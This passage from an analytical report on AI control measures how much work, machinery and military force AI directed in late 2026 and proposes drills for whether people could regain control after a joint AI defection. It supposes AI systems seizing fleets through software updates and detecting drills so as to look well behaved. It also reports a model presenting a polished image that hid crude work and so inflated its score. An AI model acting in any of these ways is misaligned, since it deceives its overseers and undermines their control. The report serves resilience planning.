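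The hackers in Ukraine tried to slow the recovery by damaging control equipment, cutting the backup power in some control rooms and flooding a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't get through. This made the crews' work harder, but the hackers had nobody at the substations to turn the crews away.

People in these cases also had plenty of outside help. Maersk bought computers from firms that the malware hadn't reached, Hugging Face reported its attackers to the police, and the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies. The CrowdStrike failure came closest to being simultaneous, since thousands of organisations needed technicians on the same morning. Even then, more than 99% of the world's Windows computers were unaffected, and the technicians could look up the repair instructions online.

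## How much work, machinery and force AI controls in late 2026

By late 2026, nobody had published a credible estimate of the share of work (measured as either labour or output), machines or weapons that AI controlled in any large country. Statisticians count the firms that use AI, researchers test which jobs it can complete, and a trade association counts factory robots. These numbers give a rough idea of where people have put AI in charge, but they are much less useful for judging whether people could take back control.

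### Work

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. In the survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that republishes the bureau's data. That was up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 21.8% in late July. Use has grown slightly faster than firms expected. Between 20% and 23% of businesses surveyed from December to early May expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

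The U.S. Census Bureau's estimate of how many firms use AI depends heavily on how it words the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. It then asked about AI used in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the figure for large firms under this wording was around 30% by February 2026 and 40.7% by October. Nobody can tell how much of the jump from 12% to 30% came from greater use of AI. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, because a presidential order had renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The figure for firms of all sizes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

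In a share of firms, a bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000, so the figure doesn't measure AI's share of labour. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study based on the same survey, found that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025 and that those firms had 32% of the workers. But 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Suppose one firm in four uses AI, each in one of its eight functions, and AI does a fifth of the work there. If all firms are the same size and the functions take equal time, AI does 0.25 × 1/8 × 1/5 of the country's work, or about 0.6%.

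Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, while about 41% of individuals in another American survey said they used generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

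Nine in ten of these executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. This is closer to Cotra's removal test than the adoption figures are. If their firms had suddenly lost access to AI, most of the executives would presumably have expected to produce about as much as before. They could be wrong, since staff may rely on AI without telling anyone. They also answered before the summer and autumn models came out. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4%.

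The numbers are much higher in tests of how much work AI could do if people let it. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An AI succeeds on a project if human judges find its version at least as good as the freelancer's. In the results of 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site. The best model had managed 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% in July 2026. The second-best model in November managed only 21.3%.

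AI's success at 41% of these projects doesn't mean it could do 41% of remote work, because the index leaves out conversations with clients, jobs that run for months and anything done by hand, as Welingelichte Kringen points out. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argued that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has since tried AI on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. At that level, somebody still has to find what the AI got wrong. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of the six models in a later round, which included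 Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

A more basic limitation of the index as a guide to reversal is that it doesn't measure how much work people have handed over to AI, and they come to depend on AI only when they hand work over. The freelancers who did the 240 projects can presumably still do them. If AI scored 90% next year and then defected, clients who still hired freelancers would lose little. A defection at the same score would do much more harm after five years in which nobody had hired a freelancer.

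Usage data show how much people delegate to AI only as a share of their AI use. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that in 77% of the business use it sampled, customers mostly delegated the task instead of working through it with Claude. In its chat app, the figure was about half. If those businesses used Claude for one task in fifty, they would have delegated about 1.5% of their work to it.

The highest figures for actual work come from the AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company also says Claude writes over 90% of its new code, according to a headline in Linford's *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta* (2026). In OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's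 research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. That makes the agents' share of workdays 76% (3.1 ÷ 4.1), but losing them wouldn't necessarily reduce OpenAI's research by 76%, because an agent may try ten approaches to a problem where a person would have tried one.

Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and results from the Remote Labor Index show why such ratings call for caution. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that was adjusted until it agreed with human judges about older models. The AI judge then credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of the projects, while human judges credited it with 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge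 could discover only by opening the model. The AI judge still put the systems in roughly the right order, so Claude's share of Anthropic's research has probably risen a good deal, even if the 26% figure is wrong. The comparison is loose, because judging who led a project is a different task from judging how good the result is.

To convert any of these figures into a share of labour, we would need to know how many hours people would take to do the same work, and how much of it they would do at all. Calculating a share of GDP would also require prices, and that share could fall as AI's work got cheaper, even while people came to depend on that work more.

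### Machines

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counted 4,664,000 industrial robots working in factories worldwide at the end of 2024. Most of them follow fixed programs. A typical welding arm repeats movements that an engineer set up, and it would continue until it ran out of parts even if every AI system defected. In the debate with Cotra, Lee observed that a simple robot can often do 90% of a task if a person puts the box of parts next to it. These robots therefore depend on people to supply their parts and repair them.

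In driverless taxis, by contrast, AI decides where the car goes from one second to the next. Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct how they behaved around school buses. That figure is old, Waymo's fleet is growing, and the count excludes Chinese operators such as Baidu. Lee thinks the technology basically works but expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless.

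The AI in these cars is specialised for driving, unlike general systems such as Claude or GPT, which can write software and plan a project. A driving program seems unlikely to join a revolt, but a general AI might take over the cars by breaking into the company's network. Waymo fixed the school-bus fault with a remote software update, and an intruder who controlled the updates could reach the whole fleet in the same way.

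A general AI could put humanoid robots to varied use more easily than other machines, but there are still few of them. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, or one for every 360 industrial robots already in use. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI sooner than Lee does, but she agreed with him that today's humanoids aren't very useful.

The number of machines that AI runs is also much smaller than the number it could reach. In a hypothetical factory with 1,000 robots, AI steers ten, another 90 follow fixed programs but take updates over the office network, and the other 900 have no connection. The federation would count 1,000, a survey of AI control would count ten, and an intruder might be able to take over or disable 100. The Ukrainian substations that hackers switched off in 2015 would fall in the middle group, because the hackers could reach them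 although no AI ran them.

Nobody has counted the machines in that middle group for a whole country, and there is no obvious total to divide such a count by. Labour can be measured in hours and output in money, but a count of machines would give a lift the same weight as a power station.

### Force

Many armies have weapons that use some AI, but no government has published the share of its force that AI controls. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems with documented autonomous or AI features, using public information up to 2024. Armies had deployed 14 of them. The list includes the American military's Maven system and Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target and can reportedly choose that target by itself. The paper gives examples rather than a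 full count, so it doesn't show how many of each system an army has.

Weapons under AI control are hard to count, partly because some attack drones can either wait for a person's approval or act without it, so whether they count depends on how soldiers use them. Definitions also differ. In submissions to the United Nations, the United States has described lethal autonomous weapons as those that can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Critics say that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, which no defecting AI would be running. The US definition would also leave out Maven, because a person still orders the strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose counting any system that needs modern AI to work and helps to decide on lethal force, even if it only advises. This would include Maven and exclude the mines. Their definition is better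 for assessing a joint defection, because an AI adviser that misled every officer at once could do more harm than a few drones.

Even an accurate count of the weapons could overstate what AI could do with them. A targeting system trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and one trained to find tanks might be poor at stopping two engineers from reaching a substation.

American policy doesn't limit the number of autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, requires them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Many new designs need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this when the need is urgent. The directive governs only the control that the department delegates, so it gives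 no protection against an AI that breaks in.

Nuclear weapons have a clearer rule. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a political statement without inspections, and it left out Russia. It also covers only the decision itself, so a president could keep sole authority to launch while AI analysed the radar data used to judge whether an attack was coming. The Pentagon's order to remove Claude in March 2026 covered systems connected with nuclear weapons, which suggests that AI's role around the decision is already a practical question.

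### Gauges closer to reversal

The table gives the most recent figure found for each measure. The gauges in the last column are this report's suggestions, except the number of workers AI would need, which is Cotra's idea.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it omits | Better gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work: use by firms | 25.0% of US firms, 19 October to 1 November 2026; Census Bureau data from Kent Applied | How much work AI does in each firm | Hours needed to return each essential service to manual operation, compared with the hours its supplies would last |
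| Work: ability | 41.3% of 240 freelance projects, 10 November 2026; Welingelichte Kringen | Whether anyone has handed the work over | Share of essential jobs that people have practised without AI in the past year |
| Work: AI research | 26% of Anthropic's research "led" by Claude, August 2026; Anthropic | Other firms, and any outside check | Share of the monitoring of AI that people could do without the systems they are monitoring |
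| Machines: factory robots | 4,664,000 at the end of 2024; International Federation of Robotics | Most follow fixed programs | Share of data-centre power that people can cut on site |
| Machines: driverless taxis | 3,067 Waymo cars, December 2025; Waymo's recall | Other fleets, and machines that AI could reach through a network | Largest number of machines that one software update can change |
| Machines: humanoid robots | About 13,000 shipped in 2025; Omdia | How many still work, and what they can do | Number of human workers AI would still need |
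| Force | No overall share; 14 deployed systems on a list of examples, data to 2024; Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Numbers of each weapon, and how soldiers use them | Share of weapons that can't fire unless a soldier beside them acts |

The time needed to return to manual operation means little unless it is compared with how long stored supplies will last. If a city's waterworks needs 30 hours to switch to manual and the city has 18 hours of clean water, the city is 12 hours short. Cutting AI's share of the work at the plant from 80% to 60% might not help, but a larger tank or a crew that could make the switch in 15 hours would close the gap. The six hours it took to restore power in Ukraine and Maersk's ten days are recovery times that people learned only after the disaster. Drills could measure such times beforehand. British regulators already ask each bank to do something similar by deciding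 how long its customers could tolerate losing an important service and showing that it can restore the service within that time.

For data-centre power, too, a government would have to know how much people couldn't cut, as well as the percentage they could. Suppose ten data centres use 100 megawatts each. At eight of them, staff can reach the breakers through doors that open with a metal key, and can also shut down the backup generators, so people can cut 80% of the total power. But if the defecting systems could survive on 50 megawatts, the other two centres would give them four times what they needed. The government would also have to count AI running on computers outside the big centres, which nobody can switch off from one room.

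The measure for weapons, by contrast, could make people look safer than they are. A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, but soldiers who get all their orders over an AI-run network may not know whom to aim at. An army could test this by switching the network off for a day and timing how long headquarters takes to reach every unit by radio or courier.

Drills would overstate how well people could cope without AI. A hospital that practises without its pharmacy system on a quiet day can borrow pharmacists from another hospital and still receive drugs, because its suppliers' systems are running. In a joint defection, both hospitals would need the same pharmacists, and deliveries might stop. Testing a whole region at once would be more realistic, but it would cost far more and could hurt patients. AI systems might also help a drill go smoothly if they detected that it was a drill. A government would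 have good reason to keep the results secret, because attackers could use a public list of places that people couldn't run by hand to choose targets.
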